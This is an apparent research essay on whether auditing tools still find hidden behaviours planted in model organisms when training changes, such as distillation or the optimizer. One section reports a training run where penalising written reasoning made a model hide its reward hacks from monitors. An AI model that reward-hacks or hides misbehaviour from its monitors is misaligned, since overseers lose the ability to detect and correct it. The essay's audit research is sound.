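Szablewski and colleagues used each of their model organisms as a teacher. The teacher wrote conversations, and they fine-tuned a clean student model on those conversations until it showed the behaviour about as often as its teacher. They paired OLMo teachers with Gemma students and vice versa to guard against subliminal learning, in which a student picks up its teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data such as lists of numbers.

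| Models | Average accuracy of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Students of trained teachers, all methods | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained with DPO on a finished model | 6.0% |
| Students of teachers trained with integrated DPO | 4.8% |

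The students scored lower on average for every behaviour and both base models, by 5.3 to 55.0 percentage points. The researchers applied the other three tools to a selection of students and found similar trends.

One possible explanation is that the teachers' training data was written in an unnatural style, which left a mark that the tools could detect. The students never saw that data, only the teachers' ordinary answers, which contained the behaviour but not the style. If this is right, the low scores come from the kind of text the students imitated, and some other kinds of training on ordinary-looking text should have the same effect.

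Distillation is the closest thing in these experiments to a training choice made for speed. But a developer who distils a model to save compute usually trains the student on a broad range of text, and often has it match the teacher's probabilities for every token. Szablewski and colleagues instead fine-tuned an already trained model to pick up one behaviour from a teacher of roughly the same size. Their result is a good reason to test auditing tools on distilled models, though the drop in accuracy could be larger or smaller in a commercial distilled model.

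### From objectives and data to optimizers

The case for rechecking audit tools when the training objective or data changes is now fairly strong. It is much weaker when the optimizer changes, because neither *AuditBench* nor the Lottery study compared optimizers. Both studies also planted behaviours by fine-tuning, but developers adopt many of the changes meant to speed up training for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text.

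The Lottery study doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training objective either. Szablewski and colleagues varied the learning rate and amount of data between methods to match the strength of the behaviours, both of which could affect how visible a behaviour is. Lubana and colleagues found that the learning rate in fine-tuning could determine whether an image classifier kept its shortcut.

Auditors also can't tell from a tool's score which mechanism a model uses. Two models might favour Italian food by the same steps, but only one might also carry a constant shift towards food, which the tools can detect. The Lottery results therefore give more direct support to the conclusion that auditors should recheck their tools than to premise 2, that speed interventions change which mechanism a network learns. This distinction may not matter much to an auditor, because a missed fault is a problem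 either way.

The planted behaviours are also simple and harmless, and the models have only about a billion parameters. Deception might involve a more elaborate mechanism. It could be easier to find because more of the network takes part, or harder because it is less tied to particular words. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours that arise earlier to be harder to detect, but they tested only the last stage of training.

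For changes closer to the optimizer, the evidence is about general properties of the network. For example, it covers how weight decay affects sparse autoencoders and how consistently attention heads recur across seeds. It doesn't show whether an auditor would miss a hidden behaviour.

A direct test would take fairly little work, because Szablewski and colleagues published their models, data and code. A researcher could plant the same three behaviours with AdamW and with Muon, tune each optimizer separately, match the strength of the behaviours and apply the four tools. Repeating the training with several data orders for each optimizer would show how much variation to expect by chance. The optimizer used in pretraining may matter more than the one used in fine-tuning, so the full experiment would need all four combinations of optimizers across the two stages.

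### A penalty on written reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers use monitors, often other language models, to check that text for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan for reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking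 became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its hacks would have missed 112 of every 1,000 at the start and 364 at the end. In a similar run that hid the reasoning from the scoring system, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

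The penalty was an accident and had nothing to do with speed. The case also concerns written reasoning, so a white-box tool that reads activations might have been unaffected. But it shows that one change to a training recipe can weaken a safety check at a leading laboratory while improving a simple metric, in this case a count of suspicious words, by 61%.

### What auditors could ask for

An auditor should first request the training recipe: the optimizer, the learning rate schedule, the strength and type of weight decay, the objectives and data sources used after pretraining, and the teacher if the model is distilled. The auditor should also ask whether any reward or penalty depended on the model's written reasoning. The final settings aren't enough, because a temporary change can have lasting effects. When Chen and colleagues suppressed attention to syntax for the first 1% of a BERT training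 run, the model's predictions still differed at the end.

Knowing how a model was trained helps an auditor only if someone has tested the auditing tools on models trained in similar ways. Sheshadri and colleagues and Szablewski and colleagues both recommend testing tools on models trained in several different ways. Szablewski and colleagues add that researchers should match the strength of the planted behaviour across models, report that strength, and include distilled models as test cases because they are cheap to produce but difficult for the tools. The most relevant test would plant known behaviours in the audited model itself, using the developer's own training process.

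Auditors could also ask for reference checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved earlier in training. In the Lottery study, activation oracles and the logit lens usually worked better when they compared a model with a version from before the behaviour was planted. Szablewski and colleagues worry that many frontier models have no natural reference. A developer could supply one for each later stage of training by saving the model just before that stage began.

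Checkpoints are less useful for judging a change of pretraining optimizer. An auditor would have to match the neurons of separately trained AdamW and Muon models before subtracting their activations.

Finally, a change of recipe should lead to a repeat of the tests on planted behaviours, because the result affects how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose an auditor starts with a probability p that a model has a certain hidden behaviour, and the tool detects the behaviour with probability d when it is there. If the tool never raises false alarms, the probability that the behaviour is present after a clean result is

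p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

With p = 10% and d = 41.1%, the probability falls to 6.1%. With d = 16.3%, the average for the distilled students, it falls only to 8.5%. An auditor who used d = 41.1% for a distilled model would be overconfident, even though the tool had worked as before.

These tests could require dozens of models. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop in detection from 41% to 16%, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 50 independent trials on each recipe, and repeated questions to one model organism don't count as independent.

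Each investigation takes little compute. Sheshadri and colleagues ran nearly 12,000 of them, testing 13 sets of tools 16 times on each of 56 models, but the investigator wrote only about 25,000 tokens in each. Making realistic model organisms takes more compute. Integrated DPO requires repeating a whole stage of training, and planting a behaviour in pretraining would take far more compute than that.

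The many records in the NanoGPT speedrun suggest that small changes are too frequent for any developer to repeat all these tests after each one. It would be more practical to require the full set after a new optimizer, a new training objective, a switch to distillation or any change that affects the text or activations that monitors read. For smaller changes, the developer could test a few planted behaviours and investigate further only if detection fell.

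### Access in late 2026

Developers have a commercial reason to keep their training recipes secret, especially the methods that speed up training, because a method that cuts training costs by a third would be just as useful to a competitor. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists training information among the things the company can't share publicly because they are commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish their evidence and conclusions.

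A team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, was the first to receive this access, which Anthropic calls "employee-like". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

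This is a considerable change from 2025, when METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees for its review of an Anthropic risk report. An evaluator with that kind of access could easily miss a change to the training recipe by not knowing to ask about it. An evaluator who works inside the company is more likely to hear about it. But general access doesn't oblige the company to tell evaluators about every important change, and an audit that depends on the recipe needs that obligation.

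The evaluators can publish much less than they see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Details of a training change made for speed would closely fit that description.

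METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. Despite the secrecy, METR also disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

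Other researchers can't repeat a test without knowing the model's training recipe. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. In July 2026, METR set out what outside investigators should find out when an AI agent acts against its developers' intentions, and what access they might need.

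Auditors and developers could avoid part of the conflict over secrecy with a blind test. One group of auditors would choose a set of behaviours, and the developer would plant them in copies of its model using its own training recipe. A second group, who didn't know the behaviours, would try to find them. The developer could publish the detection rate before and after a change of recipe without revealing what had changed. Someone independent would still have to confirm that the developer had used the real recipe, but one evaluator with inside access could do that without publishing the details.
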